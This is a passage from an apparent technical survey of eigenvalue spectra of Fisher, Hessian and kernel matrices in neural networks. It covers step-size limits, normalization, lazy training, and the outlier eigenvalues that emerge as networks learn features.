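The corresponding direction increases every output weight equally. ReLU activations are never negative, so this raises the output for every input. If each of the $n$ weights increases by $1/\sqrt n$, the step has length 1 and the output rises by about $\sqrt{n/\pi}$, whose square is $n/\pi$.

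With a width of 1,000 and many samples, the largest eigenvalue is about 318, so gradient descent needs a step size below $2/318\approx0.006$. With only 100 samples, the Fisher matrix has one eigenvalue near 335, 99 near 17, and about a million that are exactly zero. Adding a second hidden layer raises the largest eigenvalue to $0.686n$ according to the recursions, which lowers the step-size limit to 0.003.

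The formulas agree well with simulations that use 100 Gaussian samples and wide tanh, ReLU and linear networks with three layers of weights. The prediction for the mean is accurate even in narrow networks.

### Why both results hold

The two calculations differ as follows:

| | Pennington and Worah | *Universal Statistics* |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Zero | Usually nonzero |
| Biases | None | Present |
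| Outputs | As many as hidden units | Fixed number |
| Inputs | Average over all | $N$ samples |
| Mean eigenvalue | Fixed | Shrinks like $1/n$ |
| Largest eigenvalue | Fixed edge of the density | Grows like $n$ |

The disagreement about the mean is only a matter of counting outputs. With one hidden layer and $\sigma_w^2=1$, each output adds $(A+B)n$ to the trace. There are $n^2+Kn$ weights, so the mean eigenvalue is

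$$\frac{K(A+B)n}{n^2+Kn}$$

For a fixed $K$ this shrinks like $K(A+B)/n$. For $K=n$ it is $(A+B)/2$, which is the value of $m_1$ in Pennington and Worah's calculation.

The growing eigenvalue depends on $\kappa_2$. Two independent inputs have an overlap of zero, and without biases, a unit in the first hidden layer receives independent signals for them. The average product of its activations is then the square of its mean activation, so if that mean is zero, the overlap in the hidden layer is also zero. The same argument applies to every later layer, so $\kappa_2=0$ and the term that grows with $n$ at any number of samples disappears. This holds for any odd activation function, such as tanh, in a network without biases. With biases, $\kappa_2$ is no longer zero, because a unit adds the same bias to its signal for every input, which correlates its activations for different inputs.

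In the worked example, subtracting $1/\sqrt\pi$ from the ReLU lowers the off-diagonal part $\kappa_2$ from $1/\pi$ to 0 and the diagonal part $\kappa_1$ from 2 to $2-1/\pi$. Their difference stays the same, so the 99 smaller eigenvalues don't change. The top eigenvalue drops from 335 to about 17, close to the others. The eigenvalues still differ by a few because the off-diagonal entries are not exactly zero in a finite network. This shift allows a step size more than ten times as large.

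When $\kappa_2=0$, the formula for the largest eigenvalue reduces to $(L-1)\kappa_1n/N$, which stays bounded if the number of samples grows with the width. The small random entries that the calculation neglects then matter as much as the terms it keeps, and finding the spectrum requires the full random-matrix calculation of Pennington and Worah. Karakida and colleagues describe that calculation as covering a shallow, centered network without biases, and regard extending it to deep networks as an open task.

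Even if the mean activation were nonzero, the large number of outputs would hide the growing eigenvalues. Each output would add one, and $n$ of $2n^2$ eigenvalues are too few to show in the limiting density.

The growth with width also depends on the units in which we measure the weights. Studies of the neural tangent kernel write each weight as $\sigma_w/\sqrt n$ times a parameter of order 1. This divides every eigenvalue by $n/\sigma_w^2$, and in the ReLU example the largest one becomes $2/\pi$ at any width. What no rescaling of all the weights by a common factor can change is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the other nonzero ones:

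$$1+\frac{N\kappa_2}{\kappa_1-\kappa_2}$$

For a wide ReLU network, this is about 20 with 100 samples and 190 with 1,000. It grows with the number of samples, so gradient descent fits the average output quickly and everything else much more slowly.

### Testing the step-size limit

Momentum, which adds a fraction $\mu$ of the previous step to the current one, raises the step-size limit to

$$\eta_c=\frac{2(1+\mu)}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

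*Universal Statistics* proves this for a zero-loss minimum whose weights have the same random distribution as the initial weights. Its experiments use networks with four layers of weights and ten outputs, trained at many widths and step sizes with $\mu=0.9$.

In the first experiment, a random teacher network labelled 100 Gaussian inputs, so the assumptions held by construction. Every run with a step size above the predicted limit diverged within 100 steps. Some runs just below the limit also diverged, but the range of step sizes where this happened shrank as the width grew.

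The second experiment used 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with 500 images per step and a single pass through the data. The predicted limit again separated the runs that diverged from those that did not, and results on CIFAR-10 were almost the same. This test is harder because real images are not Gaussian and nothing guarantees a solution with random weights. Karakida, Akaho and Amari suggest that wide networks change so little during training that the initial eigenvalue still applies. But one pass is only 100 steps, and sharpness can change a good deal in longer runs, so the experiment shows only that the formula predicts which runs diverge at the start.

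### Softmax outputs and normalization

With softmax outputs and the cross-entropy loss, the Fisher matrix contains an extra factor $Q_n$ for each sample. Karakida and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to the width. It is at most the squared-loss value and at least that value times the largest class average of $q_k(1-q_k)$. If a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the lower bound is 9% of the squared-loss value.

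For squared loss, the $K$ large eigenvalues coincide in the limit because the outputs are interchangeable. With softmax they spread out, because the softmax factor differs between classes and samples. In tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer and ten classes, the ten largest eigenvalues were spread out well above the bulk. The theorem gives $K$ eigenvalues of order $n$, but with many samples one of them should be much smaller, because raising all the outputs by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

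Karakida and colleagues also followed the effect of the softmax factor $Q_n$ through training, in a network of width 2,000 with 100 Gaussian inputs and two classes. Without $Q_n$, the largest eigenvalue stayed constant, as expected under lazy training. With $Q_n$, it fell toward zero as the network's predicted probabilities approached 0 or 1, and the theoretical bounds, recalculated from the current probabilities, stayed close to it. A single step-size limit calculated at initialization therefore doesn't apply to cross-entropy training.

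The large eigenvalues come from the average output, so subtracting that average should remove them. In the small ReLU example, subtracting from each output its mean over the samples lowers the eigenvalue of the all-ones vector from 335 to 0, while the other 99 eigenvalues stay near 17. Karakida and colleagues prove more generally that mean subtraction in the last layer eliminates the $K$ largest eigenvalues. In their simulations with as many samples as units, the remaining spectrum stayed within a fixed range as the network grew.

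Batch normalization includes this subtraction. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, find that it drastically lowers the largest eigenvalue when applied in the last layer, under a condition on the width and the number of samples, but rarely helps in the middle layers. The middle-layer result makes sense for a ReLU network, because even if normalization gives every hidden unit an input with mean zero, the ReLU makes the mean activation positive again.

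They also find that layer normalization does not remove the large eigenvalues. It averages over the units of a layer separately for each input, so there is no reason to expect it to cancel an average over inputs.

### One sample and many layers

Dynamical isometry keeps the singular values of the input-output Jacobian near 1 at any depth. One might hope that it does the same for the Fisher matrix. Hayase and Karakida (2021), in *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, show that it does not. They study the Fisher matrix for a single input, in a network with $L$ layers of random orthogonal weights, $n$ units in each layer including the output, and no biases. Divide the matrix by $n$. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of an $n\times n$ matrix $H_L$, which we can build up layer by layer:

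$$H_{l+1}=\hat q_l\,I+W^{l+1}D^lH_lD^l(W^{l+1})^\top$$

The first term is the contribution of the new layer's weights, and the second propagates the earlier layers' contributions through the slopes $D^l$. With perfect isometry and a mean squared activation of 1, the second term preserves all eigenvalues and the first adds 1 to each, so every nonzero eigenvalue equals $L$ after $L$ layers.

Real isometric networks come close to this. For hard tanh, let $p$ be the share of units with nonzero slope. Hayase and Karakida prove that in deep networks a share $1-(L-1)(1-p)$ of the nonzero eigenvalues equals the maximum, which grows in proportion to $L$. They give the entire spectrum for $L=3$. With $p=0.99$ and each layer's gain set to 1, 98% of the nonzero eigenvalues are 3, 1% are spread between 2 and 2.04, and 1% are 1. The eigenvalues at 1 come from units saturated in the final hidden layer,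 which block the contributions of all earlier weights.

If the mean squared activation is 1, the step-size limit is $2/L$. Hayase and Karakida trained hard-tanh networks one sample at a time on 500 images from Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and accuracy collapsed close to this limit over a range of depths. In very deep networks, the test loss stayed low at some step sizes slightly above the limit. In those cases, the spectrum during training was far from its initial shape, so the theory no longer described the networks.

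The proof assumes that the slopes and the orthogonal weights are freely independent, which Collins and Hayase established for a single input. The restriction to one sample is a more serious limitation. In tests with width 100 and depth 10, the single-sample calculation described the spectrum for a small batch well. For many samples, it still gave the right mean but no longer predicted the largest eigenvalue.

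### Clusters in simple ReLU networks

Two papers from 2025 study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, one by Takeuchi and colleagues and the other by Ho, Takeishi and Takeuchi, *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information*. Both keep the hidden weights fixed at random values and train only the output weights. The Fisher matrix then doesn't depend on the trained weights, so a result at initialization holds throughout training.

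The network has $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden units and hidden weights with variance $1/m$. The inputs are again standard Gaussian, and the Fisher matrix averages over all of them. The difference from the earlier calculations is that $d$ stays fixed while $m$ grows, so that $m$ is far larger than $d^2$. Most of the trace then belongs to three groups of eigenvalues:

| Functions the network learns along these directions | Eigenvalue | Number | Value at $d=100$ | Share of trace |
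|---|---|---|---|---|
| The length $\lVert x\rVert$ | $\frac{2d+1}{4\pi}$ | 1 | 16.0 | 32% |
| The coordinates $x_j$ | $\frac14$ | $d$ | 0.25 | 50% |
| Products $x_jx_k/\lVert x\rVert$ and similar | $\frac{1}{2\pi(d+2)}$ | $\frac{d(d+1)}{2}-1$ | 0.0016 | 16% |

Together they account for at least 97.7% of the trace, regardless of the number of hidden units. The functions in the table are the kernel eigenfunctions that Takeuchi and colleagues derive.

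In the first group, the direction for $\lVert x\rVert$ raises all output weights almost equally, as in the worked example. If we set $d=m$ and double the weight variance, its eigenvalue becomes about $n/\pi$, as before. The second group's eigenvalue, $\frac14$, is the constant $\zeta$ for a ReLU. Pennington and Worah found that this part of the matrix has a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum from 0 to $4\zeta$ when there are as many inputs as hidden units. With far more hidden units than inputs, the Marchenko-Pastur law narrows to a spike at $\zeta$, where all $d$ eigenvalues lie.

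These eigenvalues predict the order in which gradient descent learns. At $d=100$ it should learn the length of the input about 64 times as fast as the coordinates, and the coordinates about 160 times as fast as the products.

Ho and colleagues checked the predicted functions in simulations and found that the errors shrink as the network widens. With 10 inputs, the mean absolute error for the first function fell from 0.016 at 10,000 hidden units to 0.006 at 100,000. Replacing the average over all inputs with a finite sample had a larger effect. The eigenvalues were within about 20% of the theory with 1,000 Gaussian samples and off by up to about 50% with 100, although the order of the groups did not change. The groups also depend on the input distribution being the same in every direction, and Ho and colleagues warn that other data could change the sizes of the eigenvalues and perhaps their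 order.

### Spectra at a known solution

The remaining question is what the Fisher matrix looks like at a minimum. In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) avoid having to find one by drawing a random teacher network and giving the student the same weights. The loss is then exactly zero and the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. They use networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases, and average over the full Gaussian input distribution.

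For a linear network, they derive the spectrum exactly. If there are at least as many hidden units as inputs, the number of nonzero eigenvalues equals the number of inputs. Each is the sum of the squared length of the output weight vector and an eigenvalue of $WW^\top$. Pennington and Worah's linear case also gives each nonzero eigenvalue as a sum $s+t$, and with a single output $s$ is the same number, close to 1, for every eigenvalue. With as many inputs as hidden units, the nonzero eigenvalues therefore range from about 1 to 5 in a large network.

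For nonlinear networks, Couto and colleagues calculated the spectra numerically. With the activation function $x+x^2$, most eigenvalues approach zero as the network grows, and the largest one diverges. With the error function, the eigenvalues form two groups, one that shrinks toward zero and one that stays in place, and none diverges. The mean-activation rule predicts both outcomes, since $x+x^2$ has a Gaussian mean of 1 and the error function has a Gaussian mean of 0.

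The number of nonzero eigenvalues also shows how many parameters the function needs. A quadratic network with 10 inputs and 10 hidden units has 110 weights, but a quadratic function of 10 variables without a constant term has only 65 free coefficients, so the Hessian has 65 nonzero eigenvalues. The error-function network can't be reduced to fewer parameters in this way, and its Hessian had full rank at every size Couto and colleagues tried. Many of its eigenvalues are tiny, however, and the smallest ones determine how fast the loss decays near the solution.

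Because the teacher is random, this solution has random weights. Couto and colleagues start the student close to the teacher, so their spectra describe the end of training only for a network that starts near such a solution.

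## Theory that follows the spectrum through training

Training makes the weights depend on the data, so calculations that treat the weights as random stop applying soon after it starts. Two kinds of theory describe the spectrum beyond that point. One studies lazy training, in which the weights move too little to change the matrices. The other allows larger changes but shows that they lie along a few directions, so the bulk of the spectrum stays random and what the network has learned appears in a few outliers.

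### Why the kernel of a very wide network stays constant

Take the network with one hidden layer again, with its output divided by $\sqrt m$:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

The derivative of $f$ with respect to any one weight is of order $1/\sqrt m$, but there are so many weights that the whole gradient has a length of order 1. The parameter vector therefore has to move a distance of order 1 to change the output by order 1, which changes a single weight by about $1/\sqrt m$.

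The second derivatives of $f$ determine how much the gradient changes as the parameters move. Mixed second derivatives between weights of different hidden units are zero, so $\nabla^2_\theta f$ consists of $m$ blocks, one per unit, with entries of order $1/\sqrt m$, and its largest eigenvalue is of the same order. Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 therefore changes the gradient by about $1/\sqrt m$. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, whose entries are inner products of gradients, changes by the same order, which is roughly 1% with 10,000 hidden units. This argument holds for a fixed number of samples. If that number grows with the width, many small changes to the kernel can add up.

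### The Hessian under lazy training

A constant kernel makes it possible to follow the whole Hessian. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, did this for fully connected networks of any depth with a smooth activation function. They let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another, keep the training set fixed, and train by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under squared loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and the residual matrix $E$ then satisfy

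$$\operatorname{tr}H^k\approx\operatorname{tr}G^k+\operatorname{tr}E^k,\qquad \operatorname{tr}G^k\to\frac{1}{N^k}\operatorname{tr}\Theta^k$$

at every time during training. The limits for the residual matrix are

$$\operatorname{tr}E^2\to\frac{1}{N^2}\,r(t)^\top\Upsilon\,r(t),\qquad r(t)=e^{-\Theta t/N}\,r(0),\qquad \operatorname{tr}E^k\to0\quad\text{for }k\ge3$$

Here $r(t)$ is the vector of output errors, and $\Upsilon$ is a second fixed kernel with entries $\operatorname{tr}[\nabla^2f(x_n)\nabla^2f(x_{n'})]$. The trace of $E$ also has a finite limit, which goes to zero as the errors do.

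These traces are sums over eigenvalues, whereas a spectral density also divides by the number of parameters. In this limit the density is only a spike at zero, but the traces $\operatorname{tr}G^k$ for all $k$ determine every nonzero eigenvalue of $G$. Those eigenvalues are the outliers, and under squared loss they stay fixed during training.

The traces of the powers of the residual matrix $E$ behave as the one-hidden-layer network suggests. $E$ has about $m$ blocks with tiny eigenvalues, of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the sum of the $k$-th powers of these eigenvalues is of order $m^{1-k/2}$. As $m$ grows, this sum stays finite for $k=2$ and vanishes for $k\ge3$. For $k=1$, the random signs of the $a_i$ cancel most of the sum.

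This also explains why the traces of $G$ and $E$ add up. The largest eigenvalue of $E$ goes to zero while $G$ stays bounded, so the product $GE$ goes to zero. When the product of two symmetric matrices is zero, they act on separate directions, and the nonzero eigenvalues of their sum are the nonzero eigenvalues of the two matrices combined. Jacot and colleagues contrast this with Pennington and Bahri's assumption that $G$ and $E$ are freely independent. The two analyses describe different limits. With a fixed training set and infinitely many parameters, the ratio $c$ of parameters to data is infinite, and for every $c\ge1$ Pennington and Bahri's model also has negative eigenvalues at any nonzero loss.

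Jacot and colleagues checked the formulas on a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, using 256 handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The first four moments, averaged over 250 random initializations, matched the predictions throughout training, and $E$ affected only the first two.

Under squared loss, the theory predicts constant sharpness, so a step size that is safe at the start stays safe. Under cross-entropy, the softmax factor still changes the eigenvalues of $G$ even though the kernel stays constant, as Karakida and colleagues observed.

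We can get feature learning at infinite width by dividing the output by a further $\sqrt m$ and multiplying the learning rate by $m$. Relative to the lazy case, this leaves $G$ unchanged and multiplies $E$ by $\sqrt m$, or about 71 for 5,000 units. The eigenvalues of $E$ are then of order 1 instead of $1/\sqrt m$, so the gradients change as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues could calculate only the first two moments of the Hessian in this case, and only at initialization.

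### Kernels with as many samples as units

In *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, Fan and Wang let the width of every layer grow in proportion to the number of samples $N$. Instead of assuming Gaussian inputs, they require only that each input has length close to 1 and that any two inputs are nearly orthogonal, with an inner product of at most some $\varepsilon$ that shrinks faster than $N^{-1/4}$. These conditions cover correlated Gaussian inputs, some mixtures of clusters, and smooth functions of independent variables.

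The conjugate kernel of layer $l$ is the matrix of inner products between the layer's activations on different samples. Scale the activation function so that $\phi(\xi)$ has mean 0 and variance 1 for a standard Gaussian $\xi$, and let $b=\mathbb E[\phi'(\xi)]$. If two inputs have a small inner product $\rho$, the average product of a unit's activations for them is $b^2\rho$, plus terms of order $\rho^2$. On the diagonal it is 1. In a very wide layer, the new kernel would therefore be about

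$$(1-b^2)\,I+b^2K_{l-1}$$

where $K_{l-1}$ is the kernel of the layer before. The neglected terms are at most of order $\varepsilon^2$ in each of $N^2$ entries, so they shift the $N$ eigenvalues by a mean square of at most order $N\varepsilon^4$. This goes to zero exactly when $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $N^{-1/4}$.

A layer with a finite number of units gives only a sample estimate of this matrix, with the units as the samples. The spectrum therefore spreads out, as in the Marchenko-Pastur law. If $\mu_l$ is the limiting spectral density of layer $l$, which has $n_l$ units, and $\gamma_l=N/n_l$, then

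$$\mu_l=\mathrm{MP}_{\gamma_l}\big[(1-b^2)+b^2\mu_{l-1}\big]$$

where $\mathrm{MP}_\gamma[\mu]$ is the spectrum of a sample covariance matrix whose true covariance has spectrum $\mu$, with $\gamma$ variables per sample.

The variance of the eigenvalues obeys the recursion $V_l=\gamma_l+b^4V_{l-1}$. For the error function $b^2=0.914$, so each layer keeps about 84% of the previous variance and adds $\gamma_l$. With as many units as samples, the variance settles near 6 in a deep network. In the infinite-width limit $\gamma_l$ is zero, so the variance decays to zero with depth and the kernel approaches the identity.

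The neural tangent kernel follows with little extra work. It is a sum over layers of the conjugate kernel times, entry by entry, a matrix of products of backpropagated slopes. For nearly orthogonal inputs, that second matrix is almost constant off the diagonal. Fan and Wang prove that the spectral density of the neural tangent kernel has the same limit as that of

$$r\,I+K_L+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}b^{2(L-l)}K_l,\qquad r=\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\big(a^{L-l}-b^{2(L-l)}\big),\qquad a=\mathbb E[\phi'(\xi)^2]$$

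where $K_0$ is the matrix of inner products between the inputs and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The predicted densities agree with those of networks of moderate size, on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10.

The theorem describes only the eigenvalue density at initialization. Unlike the infinite-width theory, it allows the kernels to change during training. In Fan and Wang's small experiments, the bulks of both kernels' spectra stretched as a network learned, and isolated eigenvalues appeared whose eigenvectors predicted the training labels well.

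### When the spectrum keeps its shape and when it changes

How much the spectrum changes can depend on the training method alone. Wang, Engel and colleagues, in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained one network in four ways from the same initial weights. The network had 1,000 inputs, 1,500 hidden units with a normalized tanh, and one output. The training set had 2,000 Gaussian inputs, and each label was a softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) of a single projection of the input, plus a small term proportional to the input's squared length and noise with standard deviation 0.3.

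| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Spectra after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | Bulk and an outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |
| Regression with the initial kernel | | 0.319 | |

The descriptions apply to the weight matrix and both kernels. The two runs that left the spectra unchanged did worse than simple regression with the initial kernel. In the run with the outlier, the corresponding eigenvector lined up with the projection that generated the labels. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, produced several outliers and a heavy tail. Wang and colleagues conclude from further runs that heavy-tailed weights alone do not cause a low test error.

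Wang and colleagues prove part of the first result. They assume that gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, that the data are Gaussian, and that there are enough hidden units per input. If the learning rate is not too large, the training loss then goes to zero, and the change in each kernel, in Frobenius norm, stays below a constant $R$ however large the network is. The squared shifts of all $N$ eigenvalues therefore add up to at most $R^2$. If $R$ were 5, for example, the typical shift among 2,000 eigenvalues would be at most 0.11, but a single eigenvalue could still move by 5. So the bulk cannot change, but an outlier can appear, and they leave open whether a network under these conditions is still lazy.

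### Outliers that split as a classifier learns

*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2025) describes the outliers exactly in a simpler model, where a linear classifier with softmax outputs learns to distinguish $k$ Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions. Suppose the cluster means are perpendicular and have length 1, the clusters are equally likely, and the noise has variance $v$ in every direction. The number of samples $n$ and the dimension $d$ go to infinity with a fixed ratio $c=d/n$, while $k$ stays fixed.

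The diagonal block of the Hessian for class $\alpha$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $\alpha$ for sample $i$. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the bulk and the outliers of this block depend on the weights only through the inner products among the class weight vectors and the cluster means. With three classes that is a $6\times6$ matrix, whatever the dimension. When stochastic gradient descent uses each sample once, these inner products follow a set of ordinary differential equations, so the bulk and the outliers can be followed in time.

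If all weights start at zero, every $p_i$ equals $1/k$, and the block is a constant times a sample covariance matrix. The true matrix is $v$ times the identity plus $1/k$ along each cluster mean. Relative to the noise, the planted variance is $1+\frac{1}{kv}$, and the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) threshold of $1+\sqrt c$ gives the condition for outliers:

$$v<\frac{1}{k\sqrt c}$$

With three classes and four samples per dimension, the noise variance must be below $\frac23$. At $v=\frac13$, the formulas give a bulk edge of 0.167 and a threefold outlier at 0.185.

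Early in training the outlier splits. The probability $p_i$ rises for samples from class $\alpha$ and falls for the others. As long as $p_i$ is below one half, $p_i(1-p_i)$ moves in the same direction, so samples from class $\alpha$ gain weight in the sum. The eigenvalue along their mean grows, while the other $k-1$ outliers shrink. The gains and losses cancel on average, so to first order the bulk does not move. In simulations with 20,000 dimensions and three classes, the split was visible after the first $n/5$ steps. If the noise is slightly above the threshold, there is no outlier at the start, but one can emerge during training.

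Random initial weights can add outliers whose eigenvectors point along those weights and are unrelated to the clusters, so an outlier near the start of training does not prove that a classifier has learned anything. The matrix of gradient products, which many papers use as the empirical Fisher matrix, has another set of thresholds, even at the same weights.

The proofs evaluate the Hessian on fresh data, independent of the classifier's training samples. Ben Arous and colleagues find much the same spectra numerically when they use the training data, but they do not prove this.

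### Negative outliers and hard directions

Most training reuses its data. Montanari and Wang (2026) study this case in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Their network has one hidden layer with $m$ units, and only the hidden weights are trained, by gradient descent on the full training set. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on a few projections of the input. The number of samples $n$ and the input dimension $d$ grow together, with the ratio $\delta=n/d$ fixed.

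Montanari and Wang divide the projections into easy and hard directions. A direction is easy if some function of the label, possibly combined with the other projections, correlates with the projection onto it. If $y=(w_*\cdot x)^2$, the label does not depend on the sign of $w_*\cdot x$, so $w_*$ is hard. If $y$ is a generic symmetric function of two projections, their sum is easy and their difference is hard.

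Under suitable conditions, a fixed number of gradient steps is enough to learn the easy directions. Montanari and Wang prove that, in the limit of large dimension, the weights are still perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of steps. Whether the network can ever learn a hard direction then depends on whether the Hessian at that point has a negative eigenvalue along it.

For a single hidden unit, the Hessian has the same form as in the model of Liao and Mahoney:

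$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ng_i\,x_ix_i^\top$$

The difference is that the weights now depend on the training data. The proof handles this much as Yang did for the Jacobian. Given everything that gradient descent has computed so far, the data matrix is a known matrix of low rank plus a fresh Gaussian one. The Stieltjes transform therefore solves the same generalized Marchenko-Pastur equation as for fixed weights:

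$$z+\frac1s=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{g}{1+g\,s/\delta}\right]$$

Training enters only through the distribution of $g$. Dynamical mean-field theory supplies this distribution by replacing the many coupled weights with one typical weight that moves under random forces. The statistics of these forces must match the averages that such weights produce.

For a single hard direction $w_*$, an outlier lies at any solution $z$ that is negative and below the bulk of

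$$z=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{g\,(w_*\cdot x)^2}{1+g\,s(z)/\delta}\right]$$

Subtracting the two equations shows what an outlier requires:

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{g\,\big((w_*\cdot x)^2-1\big)}{1+g\,s/\delta}\right]=-\frac1s$$

If the curvature $g$ were independent of $w_*\cdot x$, the left side would be zero and there would be no outlier. For an outlier to appear, the samples with a large $(w_*\cdot x)^2$ need to have the lowest curvature. With $y=(w_*\cdot x)^2$, these samples have large labels and the network's output is too small for them, so the error term contributes negative curvature.

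The threshold $\delta_{\rm NN}$ is the number of samples per dimension above which the outlier appears after many training steps. For one unit with the GeLU activation function (a smooth relative of the ReLU) learning $y=(w_*\cdot x)^2$, the theory gives a threshold of about 6.0. In simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate rose near this value. The best known efficient method needs only 0.5 samples per dimension. Starting gradient descent from that method's output instead of from random weights lowered gradient descent's threshold by a factor of about 5.

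The calculation is nearly the same for a wide hidden layer. For a convex loss and weights $a_j\ge0$ on the hidden units' outputs, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. Montanari and Wang prove that, under these conditions, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, multiplied by $m$, differs from that of the residual matrix alone by at most a constant divided by $m$. Each hidden unit has its own threshold, and the network's threshold is the lowest of these.

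The outlier also gives an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before its test error drops. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 samples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed high, and the weight vector turned toward $w_*$ only later. Random initial weights have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ with the hard direction, and a negative eigenvalue multiplies this overlap by a constant factor at each step. If $d=10{,}000$ and the overlap grows by 10% per step, it takes about 48 steps to rise from 0.01 to 1. Closer to the threshold, the eigenvalue separates less from the bulk and the overlap takes longer to grow.

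The results on the bulk, the outlier and the threshold are theorems. The argument that the outlier leads to learning is heuristic, supported by simulations, because learning takes a number of steps that grows with $\ln d$ and the theorems cover only a fixed number. Montanari and Wang also assume that the loss and the activation function have bounded derivatives. Otherwise $g$ could be arbitrarily negative, and the bulk might have no lower edge for an outlier to separate from.

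### Outliers in the weight matrices

The same kind of transition takes place in the weight matrices themselves, where it is easier to follow. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, start with a linear network of one layer that learns a teacher matrix $uv^\top$ of rank one, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. There are $D$ inputs and $rD$ outputs, the initial weights are Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2/D$, and the training data are unlimited and Gaussian. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the weight matrix is

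$$W_t=(1-\eta)^t\,W_0+\big[1-(1-\eta)^t\big]\,uv^\top$$

Gradient descent shrinks the random part and builds up the signal. An outlier appears in the spectrum of $W_tW_t^\top$ once the signal exceeds the random part by the BBP criterion:

$$1-(1-\eta)^t>r^{1/4}\sigma_w(1-\eta)^t$$

Solving for $t$ gives the critical time for any step size below 1,

$$t_c=\frac{\ln(1+r^{1/4}\sigma_w)}{-\ln(1-\eta)}$$

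With half as many outputs as inputs and $\sigma_w=1$, the outlier appears at step 6 for $\eta=0.1$ and at step 61 for $\eta=0.01$. It appears after a single step only if $\eta$ exceeds 0.457. In simulations with $100 \times 200$ matrices, the outlier's position closely matches the prediction.

At $t_c$, the top eigenvector of the weights begins to reveal the teacher's direction. In the linear model, learning is already under way by then, and nothing special happens to the loss at the transition because the distance to the teacher shrinks by the same factor $1-\eta$ at every step. Park and colleagues also suggest detecting the transition without knowing the teacher, by training from several random starts and checking whether the top eigenvectors agree.

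For nonlinear units the formula covers only the first step. Two averages over the activation function, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, rescale the signal and the shrinkage, and the critical step size becomes

$$\eta_c\approx\Big(\mu_2+\frac{\mu_1}{r^{1/4}\sigma_w}\Big)^{-1}$$

The step size that shrinks the bulk fastest is $1/\mu_2$. For ReLU units $\mu_1=\frac14$ and $\mu_2=\frac12$, so in the example above $\eta_c$ is 1.25, or 63% of that step size, compared with 46% for linear units. In simulations with tanh units, the boundaries from the first step still separated the regimes after 75 steps. With ReLU units, the boundary for the outlier behaved much as in the linear model, where it moves to smaller step sizes during training. Park and colleagues report a similar map of step sizes and initial variances for deep networks on real datasets, but their evidence is empirical.

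In a deep network the signal is not independent of the initial weights, because the activations and the backpropagated errors that make up each update have themselves passed through those weights. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, extend the theory to this case. They write a weight matrix with $N_1$ rows and $N_0$ columns, after $S$ updates of rank one, as

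$$W=W_0+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\sum_{t=1}^{S}g(t)\,\phi(t)^\top$$

where $\phi(t)$ holds the activations that enter the layer and $g(t)$ the error signals that come back to it, both suitably scaled. The calculation has two levels. A first mean-field calculation gives the correlations of these vectors over time and their responses to small disturbances. The outliers of $\frac{1}{N_1}W^\top W$ are then the values of $z$ at which a matrix of size $4S\times4S$, built from the correlations and responses, has determinant zero. The bulk keeps its Marchenko-Pastur shape.

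If there were a single update that did not depend on $W_0$, the responses would vanish and the condition would reduce to

$$\frac{1}{\mathcal G(z)}-\sigma^2\frac{N_0}{N_1}=C^gC^\phi$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the initial weights, $\mathcal G(z)$ is the average of $1/(z-\lambda)$ over the Marchenko-Pastur bulk, and $C^g$ and $C^\phi$ are the mean squared entries of $g$ and $\phi$. For a square matrix this has a solution above the bulk only if $C^gC^\phi>\sigma^2$, which is the ordinary BBP threshold. The response terms correct it for the dependence between signal and noise.

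The theory applies to nonlinear networks of any depth under $\mu$P, a way of scaling weights and learning rates that keeps feature learning at infinite width. The batch size, input dimension and number of steps must stay fixed as the width grows. In a tanh network with three hidden layers and ten inputs, the predicted outliers matched the measured ones. Solving the equations for realistic tasks usually takes too much computation, which grows with the cube of $S$, the batch size times the number of steps. Lauditi and colleagues therefore only checked whether convolutional networks show the same pattern, and found that they did on CIFAR-10. At widths from 256 to 2,048, the bulk stayed in place over thousands of steps, and a few outliers moved in almost the same way at every width.

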